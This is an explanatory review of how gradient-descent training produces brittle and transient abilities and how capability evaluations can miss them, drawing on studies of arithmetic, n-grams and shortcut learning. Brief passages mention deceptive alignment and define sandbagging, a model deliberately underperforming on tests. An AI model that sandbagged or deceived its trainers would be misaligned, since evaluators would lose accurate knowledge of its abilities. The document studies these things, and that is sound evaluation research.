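# Transient and brittle capabilities in models trained by gradient descent, and how evaluations detect them

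## Training, checkpoints and what a test measures

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. During training it picks up rules of thumb, some of which it later drops or replaces. An ability that a model has halfway through training may therefore be *brittle*, meaning that it works on only some of the inputs where it should. It may also be *transient*, meaning that it is gone from the model's behaviour by the end of training.

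Both kinds of ability matter to people who test AI models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, because they want to notice such a skill while it is still crude. They mostly give the model questions or tasks and mark its responses. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) classes this as behavioural analysis, which treats the model as a black box, and distinguishes it from research that follows the internal machinery as it forms. How much warning the black-box approach can give depends on how training builds abilities and on what a test score measures.

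### How training changes a network

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a network as layers of connected units, with a weight that sets the strength of each connection. The weights start as random numbers, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts them.

Gradient descent needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. A language model predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or, in arithmetic experiments, often a single digit). The usual loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 2.3 when p = 0.1, about 0.7 when p = 0.5, and zero only when p = 1.

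In one *step*, the computer runs a batch of training examples through the network, works out their average loss L, and calculates for every weight how fast L would rise if that weight rose a little. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Every weight then moves a short way against its slope:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. For example, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small arithmetic networks of about 10.6 million weights with 512 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.001, using a common variant of the formula that also takes recent gradients into account. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the weights after some number of steps. Training overwrites the weights, so researchers can test the model as it was at step 6,000 only if they kept a checkpoint from that step.

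Large language models are trained in several stages. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person's preference or an automatic check supplies a score, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so the model doesn't need correct text to copy. Developers typically alternate between these later stages and testing until the model meets their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

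At every stage of training, the update depends on the loss or reward at the current weights and doesn't account for what a change might make possible ten thousand steps later. So a partial rule that lowers the loss gets stronger, even if it doesn't lead to a better one, and it stays while it helps. Later steps can overwrite it when a better rule appears, because the update doesn't account for past usefulness either.

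Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also uses this short-sightedness of gradient descent to question whether training would gradually give a model the long-term goals it would need to deceive its trainers. Slightly longer-term goals would compete with the immediate task before they were strong enough to improve performance, so gradient descent should push against them. This reasoning applies only if the change immediately increases the training loss, because gradient descent would not push against a change that leaves the loss the same.

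### Addition without carrying

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) splits the school method of addition into four steps: add the digits in each column, check which sums reach ten, find where each carried one belongs, and add it. A hypothetical model does only the first step and writes down the last digit of each column's sum. It correctly answers 23 + 45 with 68, but it answers 27 + 45 with 62 instead of 72 because it never carries the one.

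A *heuristic* is a learned rule that gives right answers on some inputs without solving the whole task. A *strategy* is a way a network solves a task that could also be solved another way. For example, a network could add numbers by the full carrying method or by memorising a table of sums.

*Coverage* is the share of a task's inputs on which an ability works. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to nine or less, so if all digits are equally likely, the no-carry rule gives the right answer for 0.55ⁿ of the sums of two n-digit numbers. That is 55% for one digit, 30% for two, 17% for three and 5% for five. The same model has different coverage in each case because coverage depends on the choice of test questions as well as on the rule.

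Training scores each digit separately. On five-digit sums, the rule always gets the units digit right, the tens digit 55% of the time, and each higher digit about half the time. Overall, it gets roughly three digits in five right, compared with one in ten for random guessing. Moving towards the rule therefore lowers the loss considerably, even though a model that followed it would score 5% on a test that marks whole answers.

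Something similar happens in real networks. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer (transformers are the design behind today's language models) on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. In the middle columns, the loss fell faster on cases that needed only the plain digit sum than on cases that also needed a carry from the previous column. They had predicted this kind of order from each subtask's frequency and its share of the loss, which was about half for the plain digit sum and about 5% for passing a carry through a column that already adds up to nine. The trained model could add 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one such column, but could not reliably add 445 + 555, where it passes through two.

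So this network's ability was still brittle when training ended, but not all transformers have this limitation. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small transformers that resolve carries across several columns, in numbers of 5 to 13 digits.

The no-carry rule is only one of the partial rules that a network can learn for addition. In the experiments of *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), transformers trained to add two numbers of up to four digits first learned the leading digit of the answer, a 0 or a 1 that depends entirely on carrying, while the overall loss was still flat. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add four numbers at once, and these learned the highest digit first and worked downwards, the reverse of the order taught in school. They attribute this to training fitting the most accessible correlations in the data first. A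 tester who guesses the crude version of an ability from how a child would learn it may therefore guess wrong, because what is easy for a network may not look easy to a person.

An ability is *brittle* if it fails when the input changes but the task does not, such as when 23 + 45 becomes 27 + 45. It is *transient* if it is present at some checkpoints but absent from the behaviour of later ones. Detecting transience therefore requires testing at least two checkpoints, while brittleness can be detected with one.

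Zhao and colleagues trained networks to identify the larger of two four-digit numbers. The networks first learned to compare the leading digits. Around step 200, their accuracy dropped slightly and briefly on pairs that differed only in the leading digit, because they had begun to learn the answer "equal" from the other, identical digits. They later learned to reconcile the two patterns. Kendiukhov's list of the field's findings includes a better-known case, in which some networks acquire and then lose in-context learning (using examples in the prompt to solve a task, without changing the weights).

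### What a score mixes together

A model that does badly on an addition test may be unable to add, may have an unreliable ability to add, or may have the ability but not show it. The score alone is not enough to determine which.

An *ability*, or capability, is what a model can do under some way of asking, not just what it does by default. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (using it successfully on a given occasion). The word "tried" is awkward for a computer program, and in practice testers vary how they ask and see what happens.

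*CreditAudit* (2026) uses c(x; π) for the expected correctness of a model's answer to question x under protocol π, which includes the system prompt, the format rules and any other instructions around the question. A standard test reports the average of c over its questions for a single π. *CreditAudit* concludes that capability is relative to the protocol. On the definition above, however, the ability to answer x is closer to the highest c(x; π) that any fair protocol reaches, and a fair protocol must not reveal the answer.

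An average score cannot distinguish between two forms of unreliability. The *pass rate* is the probability that one sampled answer to a given question is correct. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses it to sort tasks into those a model practically cannot solve, those it solves dependably, and those in between. The upper threshold is meant to keep lucky guesses from counting as ability. On two-digit sums, the no-carry model has a pass rate near 1 on 30% of the questions and near 0 on the rest. Another model might have a pass rate of 0.3 on every question. Both score about 30%. If each question is asked ten times, the second model will get nearly all of them right at least once, while the first will still get only about 30%.

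A tester can also sort the questions by what makes them hard. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which estimates the underlying factors that caused the result. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes the second approach. It rates the demands of each test item and derives a profile of the model that can be used to predict results on new items. For addition, the obvious demand is the number of carries. When the sums are sorted this way, a score of 30% becomes 100% on sums without a carry and zero on all others, which describes the model far better. As *Evaluating AI Evaluation* acknowledges, the tester needs to understand what makes an item difficult, and for a dangerous ability in a half-trained model, nobody may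 know that yet.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, give a clear example of an ability that is present but not shown. They trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in the training data. Under plain prompting, some of their five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others failed throughout. They then tested the saved checkpoints in two other ways, by exaggerating the colour values in the input and by shifting the model's internal activations. With either method, all five runs produced the right image from about 6,000 steps, and no method worked before then. A plain test could therefore have given the same failing result at step 3,000, when the ability was absent, and at step 7,000, when it was present.

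The effect was stronger in a version with photographs of faces, where plain prompting did not produce women in hats within two million training steps but intervening on the model's internals did. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models are small and the data mostly artificial, but the result is enough to show that a model can have a capability that plain prompting does not elicit.

*Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated sampling or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that on certain multi-step tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version. Further training is the most powerful method and the hardest to interpret, because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. If a tester fine-tunes the no-carry model on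 ten thousand sums with carries and it then adds perfectly, the new score is weak evidence of what the old weights could do. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on purpose.

Scores can also overstate ability. The no-carry model gets full marks on a test made up entirely of sums without a carry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that systems often do well in tests before release and worse in real conditions. Brittle abilities would produce such a gap whenever they cover most of the test questions but fewer of the cases that come up in real use.

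### The argument for broad testing

A hopeful line of thought runs from these facts about training to a conclusion about safety:

1. On the way to a reliable ability, training passes through crude heuristics.
2. Crude heuristics fail on many inputs.
3. Their partial successes and failures are visible in the model's inputs and outputs.
4. Therefore sufficiently broad testing finds the ability before it becomes reliable.

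Premises 2 and 3 are in some tension. Someone testing for a dangerous ability learns most from the model's successes, because a failure looks the same whether the ability is crude or missing. The more inputs a heuristic fails on, the fewer successes there are to find. For example, the no-carry model gets 95% of five-digit sums wrong.

Premise 1 is a claim about the order in which networks learn simple and complex rules, which is the subject of the next section. It also bears on what happens later in training, since a different strategy can replace the first, or an ability can fade before it becomes reliable. The sections on replaced strategies and on the checkpoints of real language models cover these cases. The section on brittleness tests premise 2. Premise 3 depends on whether a model shows what it can do, which is covered in the section on the abilities that input-output tests miss. The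 words "sufficiently broad" and "before" in the conclusion mean that a test must include enough questions to hit the inputs where a crude ability works, and must be run at the right moments in training. Two later sections calculate how large a test must be and how far apart tests can be.

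## How simple rules are learned before complex ones

The first premise of the argument for broad testing is that models learn crude heuristics on the way to a reliable ability. For one very simple type of network, researchers can calculate exactly what the network will learn and when, which explains why it learns some rules early. In experiments, image classifiers and language models learn in a similar order, and they seem to keep many of their early rules.

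### A network that can be solved exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how deep linear networks learn during training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. Such a network multiplies its input by one table of weights to get the values of a hidden layer, then multiplies those by another table to get its output. A single table could produce the same output, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. Any effect it has on the order of learning comes from depth alone, which is why *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) still uses these networks.

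In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network is given an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and learns to list its properties, such as whether it can move or fly. The singular value decomposition, a standard method from matrix algebra, splits the correlations between items and properties into components. One component distinguishes animals from plants, and another distinguishes birds from fish. Each has a strength, s, which measures how much of the data it accounts for. The animal–plant component is stronger than the bird–fish one.

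The network stores a component in a weight going into the hidden layer, w1, and a weight coming out, w2. The size of the component in the network's output is their product, a = w1·w2, and the component is fully learned when a = s. The error is ½(s − a)², so gradient descent with small steps changes the two weights at these rates:

T dw1/dt = w2 (s − a)

T dw2/dt = w1 (s − a)

T is a time constant, equal in the 2013 paper to one divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so neither can grow quickly while both are tiny. If they start out equal, their product follows

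T da/dt = 2a (s − a)

and the solution, which appears in both papers, is

a(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a0)

where a0 is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. At first a grows roughly as a0 e^(2st/T), so doubling the strength of a component doubles its exponential growth rate. It reaches half its final size at t = (T/2s) ln(s/a0 − 1). The table gives this time for three strengths with T = 1, along with the time for a network that has no hidden layer, where Saxe and colleagues found that a(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/T)) + a0 e^(−t/T).

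| Strength s | Hidden layer, a0 = 0.01 | Hidden layer, a0 = 0.000001 | No hidden layer, a0 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.7 |

Networks with a hidden layer learn stronger components first, but there is no such order without a hidden layer. Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct because they delay each component's growth without changing how long that growth takes. With a0 = 0.01, the component of strength 1 is 12% complete when the component of strength 2 is half complete. With a0 = 0.000001, the stronger component passes 90% before the weaker one reaches 10%.

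This staggered growth can produce a temporary mistake. Suppose there are only two items, a canary, which can move and fly, and a salmon, which can move and swim. The stronger component (s = √3, about 1.7) describes what they have in common. It makes both move and gives each a half-share of flying and of swimming. The weaker component (s = 1) describes how they differ. It adds half to the canary's flying and subtracts half from the salmon's, and does the reverse for swimming. The answers are right once both components are complete, but the stronger one grows first. With a0 = 0.01, the network's output for "a salmon can fly" therefore rises from about zero to 0.25 at t = 2, then falls back towards zero.

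Saxe and colleagues call these mistakes illusory correlations and compare them to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They proved that a network without a hidden layer never makes them. In the network with a hidden layer, both components only grow, so the prediction about the salmon appears and then disappears even though training removes nothing from the weights. The disappearance of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the network has discarded a rule.

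Strength isn't quite the same as simplicity, because it also depends on how common something is in the data. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among N_o items and N_f features in total. The network learns the category only if

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

is above 1, where SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) compares how often the features occur inside and outside the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features passes, since C is about 1.26. A category of 30 items and 30 features has C of about 0.71, and the network never learns it, although it is no harder to describe. By the same reasoning, a skill that only a small part of the training data calls for may come late, or not at all, even if the rule behind it is simple.

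The derivation assumes small training steps, uncorrelated inputs and starting weights arranged so that the components don't interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues tested the formula by simulating networks that started from small random weights, and the learning curves stayed close to it. The curves for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer also stayed close, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, calls an exact solution for any depth and any data a gold standard of understanding, but ordinary networks don't have one.

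### Simple statistics first in image classifiers

For ordinary networks, researchers compare a partly trained network with a simpler model or test it on simpler data. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) used a linear classifier as the simpler model. A linear classifier of images multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The researchers trained networks on four two-way classification tasks, such as distinguishing animals from objects in small photographs, and measured how much of each network's performance a linear classifier could explain.

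Their measure is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where Y is the correct label, F is the network's answer and L is the linear classifier's answer. I(F; Y) is the information that the network's answer gives about the label. The second term is the information it still adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. If μ equals I(F; Y), the network has learned nothing useful beyond the linear rule.

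Until the networks matched the linear classifier's performance, that classifier explained most of their success. On one photograph task, it explained 80% when their performance matched, compared with 31% for a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels. The networks then kept improving, but the amount of their success that the linear classifier explained, μ, stayed level, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. So the networks still gave correct answers where the linear rule does. Because μ compares only answers, it can't show whether the original rule remained in the weights or a better rule had absorbed it.

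Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed that a model can use simple statistics of the data before more detailed ones, even when its rule doesn't become more complex. They trained a single artificial neuron, which can only draw a straight boundary, to separate points from two rectangles. The boundary first depended on the average position of each class. It then rotated to account for how the points spread around those averages, and later moved towards the best possible boundary, which depends on finer details of the shapes.

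They found the same with ResNet18, an image network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made three artificial copies of the training set. The crudest kept only the average of each class's pixels and their covariance, meaning how the pixel values vary together, and the other two were increasingly realistic. They trained a separate network on each copy and tested all of them on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest copy was as accurate as one trained on the real photographs, so anything in the photographs beyond averages and covariances made no difference to accuracy during that time. The networks trained on the more realistic copies matched the one trained on real photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

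Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed this set-up by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. They edited photographs so that each pixel followed the statistics of a different class. A dog edited this way still looks like a dog to a person, but between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 of training, the networks tended to classify the edited images as the other class, most often at step 512. They also generated images that matched a class's averages and covariances but were otherwise random. The networks classified these well early in training but later lost the ability.

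This ability is clearly transient, and an ordinary test would miss it. The artificial versions of CIFAR-10 classes such as aeroplanes and dogs look nothing like the real things, so a tester who chose recognisable pictures would never include them. Belrose and colleagues found the ability because they already had a theory of what the network would learn first.

One explanation for why models learn simple statistics first comes from writing the loss as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistics (averages, covariances and so on). Each term is divided by a factorial (2, 6, 24 and so on), so at the start of training the early terms account for most of the loss, and gradient descent can reduce the loss most by fitting them. The argument is informal, because the sizes of the terms change during training.

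### From word frequencies to copying

Belrose and colleagues also proved that, for text, the frequencies of n-grams (runs of n tokens or words) are the counterparts of averages and covariances. A one-word frequency is how common "the" is, and a two-word frequency is how often "York" follows "New". If models learn simple statistics first, a language model should learn the frequencies of single words, then pairs, then longer sequences.

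In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested this on 1,418 model checkpoints. Most came from small models they trained on the same text in the same order, using three designs (a transformer and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV). The rest came from open models, including models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 12 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they recorded the probability the model gave to words in sentences outside its training data. They compared these probabilities with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, and with how close each word is in meaning to the words before it.

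In every model, the predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then two-word frequencies, and so on up to five. As the resemblance to longer sequences grew, the resemblance to shorter ones declined. At its peak, a simple weighted sum of word frequency, five-word probability and similarity of meaning explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, and it still explained at least half at the end of training, even for the largest models. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the three designs trained on the same text correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself determine the order of these phases. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier, but of the two GPT-2 sizes tested, the smaller one did.

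These results measure how closely the predictions resemble the heuristics, but a model can match word frequencies without containing a separate rule for them. Even late in training, the models, especially the smaller ones, gave common words more probability than the five-word frequencies justified, so the results also don't show that longer sequences simply replace shorter ones.

A language model can also copy patterns from its context. For example, if a story introduces Ada Quillfeather, a model can predict "Quillfeather" the next time "Ada" appears, even if the name was never in its training data. The parts of a transformer that do this include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which these parts appear only after a model has learned to predict the n-grams in its training data. They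 also found that larger models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the last phase, when n-grams explained less of their predictions.

A model can regain lost performance by learning to use its context. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models on artificial text that reproduced only the word or word-pair frequencies of the training data. The loss on this text fell early in training, rose as the models came to depend on longer patterns, and then fell to a new low. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, which lets a model infer the unusual text's statistics from the part it has already processed. A tester with only an early and a late checkpoint would see an improvement but miss both the temporary rise in loss and the change in how the model predicts the text.

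### How language models do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the rules inside language models to learn how these models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". They analysed Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, but mostly reported results for Llama3-8B. That model reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method of column arithmetic needs.

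The researchers first looked for the components the model uses for arithmetic. They gave the model "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with what it had produced for "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component contributed to the calculation. They found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position in the prompt, where later MLP layers produce the answer. When they replaced the output of every other component with its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

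They then made the same replacements for single neurons and found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough. To find out what each one did, they plotted its activity for different pairs of numbers and checked which answers it made more likely. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. An automatic procedure compared the arithmetic problems that activated each neuron most with those that fit each type of rule, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. It matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

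Rules this narrow can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 140 to 165. Each raises the scores of many wrong answers, but only 158 gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

To test this causally, they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The drop was only partial because other rules also supported the right answer, and because some neurons didn't respond to every sum that fitted their rule. In another test, disabling the neurons whose rules fitted a particular sum did much more damage than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't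 fit it. So a person who knows the rules can predict which neurons the model needs for a given sum.

The model still gets some sums wrong. Among 100 sampled questions, Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristic neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right, which is evidence against an explanation they had considered, that the model has too few rules for the sums it gets wrong. However, the neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less when the model was wrong.

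The researchers analysed Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000, to see how the rules developed. The heuristic neurons of the final model appeared gradually. Each earlier checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that the final model lacked, but the neurons it shared with the final model provided on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that a different mechanism did the arithmetic midway through training before the heuristics replaced it.

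The analysis doesn't cover the first 16% of training, when a different mechanism could have produced the model's first correct answers. It also counts a heuristic as the same only if the same neuron implements it, so a heuristic that moved to another neuron would look like one lost and another gained. The real turnover may therefore have been lower than it seems.

Even so, training this model mostly added new rules to old ones and changed how much each contributed, rather than replacing one strategy with another. Other networks do replace their strategies, most famously in grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples later switches to a general method. The arithmetic study shows that a model can also become fairly reliable by combining many crude rules that together cover most of a task, even if none of them becomes less crude. Premise 2, that crude heuristics fail on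 many inputs, is therefore true of each rule but much less true of the model as a whole.

Gradual build-up helps people who test checkpoints, because the model spends a long period getting some sums right and others wrong. It also means that there may be no clear point at which a crude ability becomes reliable.

Earlier research on facts also found that crude rules persist. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied models that fill in blanks, such as "Barack Obama was born in [blank]". One crude rule is to answer with the place that most often appears alongside the name, whatever the sentence asks. They trained one such model, RoBERTa-base, through 83 passes over its data and estimated how much such rules influenced its answers at each checkpoint. The influence of word associations levelled off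 after about 20 passes and remained until the end. The influence of having seen the exact sentence was close to zero at first and began to grow slowly after about 30. These estimates suggest that the model learned the associations first and added memorised sentences later, but they come from existing data and depend on the researchers having accounted for every other influence on the answers.

### Where the ordering holds and where it fails

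Researchers have proved that, under the assumptions above, deep linear networks learn strong components first. Theory also covers some small nonlinear cases. Refinetti and colleagues derived mathematically the order in which their single neuron learns statistics, and they cite theoretical work in which two-layer networks learn simple linear functions before more complex ones. For large language models, the evidence is experimental, and the largest model that Michaelov and colleagues tested has 12 billion weights. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) extended this evidence to a model trained on far more text. They compared Pythia, trained on 300 billion tokens, with OLMo3-7B, trained on 5.9 trillion.

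The researchers tested grammar by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a correct and an incorrect word form, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". They measured meaning by how similar the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model at a given checkpoint was to its list at the end of training. In Pythia, the preference for correct forms began to develop within the first 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. Word representations began to settle only after 1 billion tokens and were not stable until after 100 billion. OLMo3 showed the same order, with grammar levelling off between 10 and 100 billion tokens and representations at about 2 trillion, but its published checkpoints start too late to show when its grammar began to develop.

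The evidence about grammar is stronger than the evidence about meaning. A word's representation can keep changing after the model uses the word correctly, so a representation that stabilizes late doesn't prove that the model learned the word's meaning late. The study suggests that the order of learning stays the same with much more training data, but the timing changes considerably. A tester therefore couldn't use the token counts at which abilities appeared in Pythia to schedule tests for OLMo3.

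The order does not hold in networks without a hidden layer, as the table shows, and it can also fail when the starting weights are large. If a0 is 0.4 instead of 0.01, the component of strength 1 reaches half its final size at t = 0.20, before the component of strength 2 does at t = 0.35. The component of strength 0.5 is already at 80% of its final size when training starts.

This matters for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which start from an already trained model. If pre-training has left a complex skill partly learned, a little further training could complete it before the model learns a simpler skill from scratch. Refinetti and colleagues found that image networks still learned simple statistics first when they started from weights trained on another set of photographs. But that experiment tested how a network learns a new classification task, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous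 skill becoming reliable after brief fine-tuning, with few checkpoints at which a tester could detect a cruder form of it.

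## Why early abilities are often brittle

The second premise of the argument for broad testing is that crude heuristics fail on many inputs. An ability can be unreliable for at least four reasons. The model may have learned a rule that covers only part of the task, or one that depends on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Several rules may fit the training data equally well, so chance decides which one the model learns. Or the model may have the ability before ordinary prompts can elicit it. Each problem would look different to a tester, and more training doesn't fix all of them.

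### Rules that cover part of a task

The no-carry rule for addition is an invented example of partial coverage. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a real one in how Pythia models handle ambiguous words. "Lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". For pairs of sentences like these, the researchers measured the distance between the model's internal representations of the ambiguous word, and how much of the variation in people's judgments of relatedness these distances explained.

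In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, the ability appeared early but stayed weak. The model had almost reached its final score of 15% by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training. A model with 410 million weights finished at 52%, compared with 64% for human judges. The small model's score rose at about the time two attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, began to link "lamb" to the word before it.

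In all the original sentences, the clue stood directly before the ambiguous word. When Rivière and Trott separated the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the heads linked "lamb" to "of" instead of "friendly", because it had mostly learned to attend to the previous word. The other head still attended to the clue. When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to it. The larger model had several heads that attended to the clue in all these versions.

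A tester who varied the sentences in this way would see the model succeed on one pattern and fail on others. In the small model, disabling the head that could find a separated clue did more damage early in training, while disabling the one that followed the previous word did more damage later. This doesn't fit a simple progression from crude parts to better ones. Rivière and Trott had no human judgments for the altered sentences, so they could test only the heads on them, not the model's overall performance.

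Partial coverage can also remain when training is complete. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Single-layer models were perfect at the lengths used in training but failed at 40 digits, however wide the layer was. The researchers trained every model until it stopped improving, so more training of the same kind would not have helped.

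### Shortcuts in sentence inference

Unlike the no-carry rule, which does part of the right calculation, a *shortcut* relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the spots they thought were cancerous. The ink would be missing when a doctor used the classifier to make the initial judgment.

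*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied shortcuts in sentence inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by identifying who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever the premise contains all the words of the second sentence. The word-matching method would also produce a yes for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", where the correct answer is no.

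They considered three such rules and counted how often each agreed with the correct labels in MNLI, a standard training set for this task. The last column of the table follows from their counts, in which the cases for each rule include those for the rules below it.

| Answer yes if the second sentence is ... | Cases that support the rule | Cases that contradict it | Share the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
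| made up of words from the first | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A rule that is right nine times out of ten lowers the loss as soon as the model begins to follow it. The exceptions do less to weaken the rule than their number suggests. In 133 of the 261 cases that contradict the word-overlap rule, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these cases by adding another crude rule about negation and keeping the word-overlap rule.

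To find out which rules models had learned, the researchers built a test called HANS, which has 5,000 sentence pairs on which each of the three rules gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models, and all four did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the first sentence implied the second. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

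A score so far below the 50% expected from guessing suggests that the models were consistently applying a wrong rule. It doesn't show that BERT was unable to use word order. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite another study in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, and they found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe. They attribute much of the problem to MNLI, which provided too little signal for the models to learn a better rule.

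A tester would therefore see high scores on ordinary questions and failures on questions reworded to break the correlation. Adding more questions from the same source helps much less, because they contain the same correlation. Building HANS required guessing which shortcuts the models might be using, then writing questions to expose them. The HANS experiments also tested fully trained models, so their results don't link shortcuts to an early stage of training.

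### Training runs that learn different rules

The word-overlap rule fits MNLI slightly worse than real understanding would. If two rules fit the training data equally well, the training loss doesn't favor the better one, and which one the model learns can depend on small differences set by the *random seed*, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary MNLI questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. On the HANS questions that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

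The models' scores were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS but varied widely on the sixth, where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the runs that did relatively well on these questions and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Further training with small steps might therefore not have moved a model from one group to the other.

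D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from the surgical ink case, where the data push every model towards the shortcut. Repeated runs should share a defect that comes from the data, whereas underspecification makes runs differ from one another.

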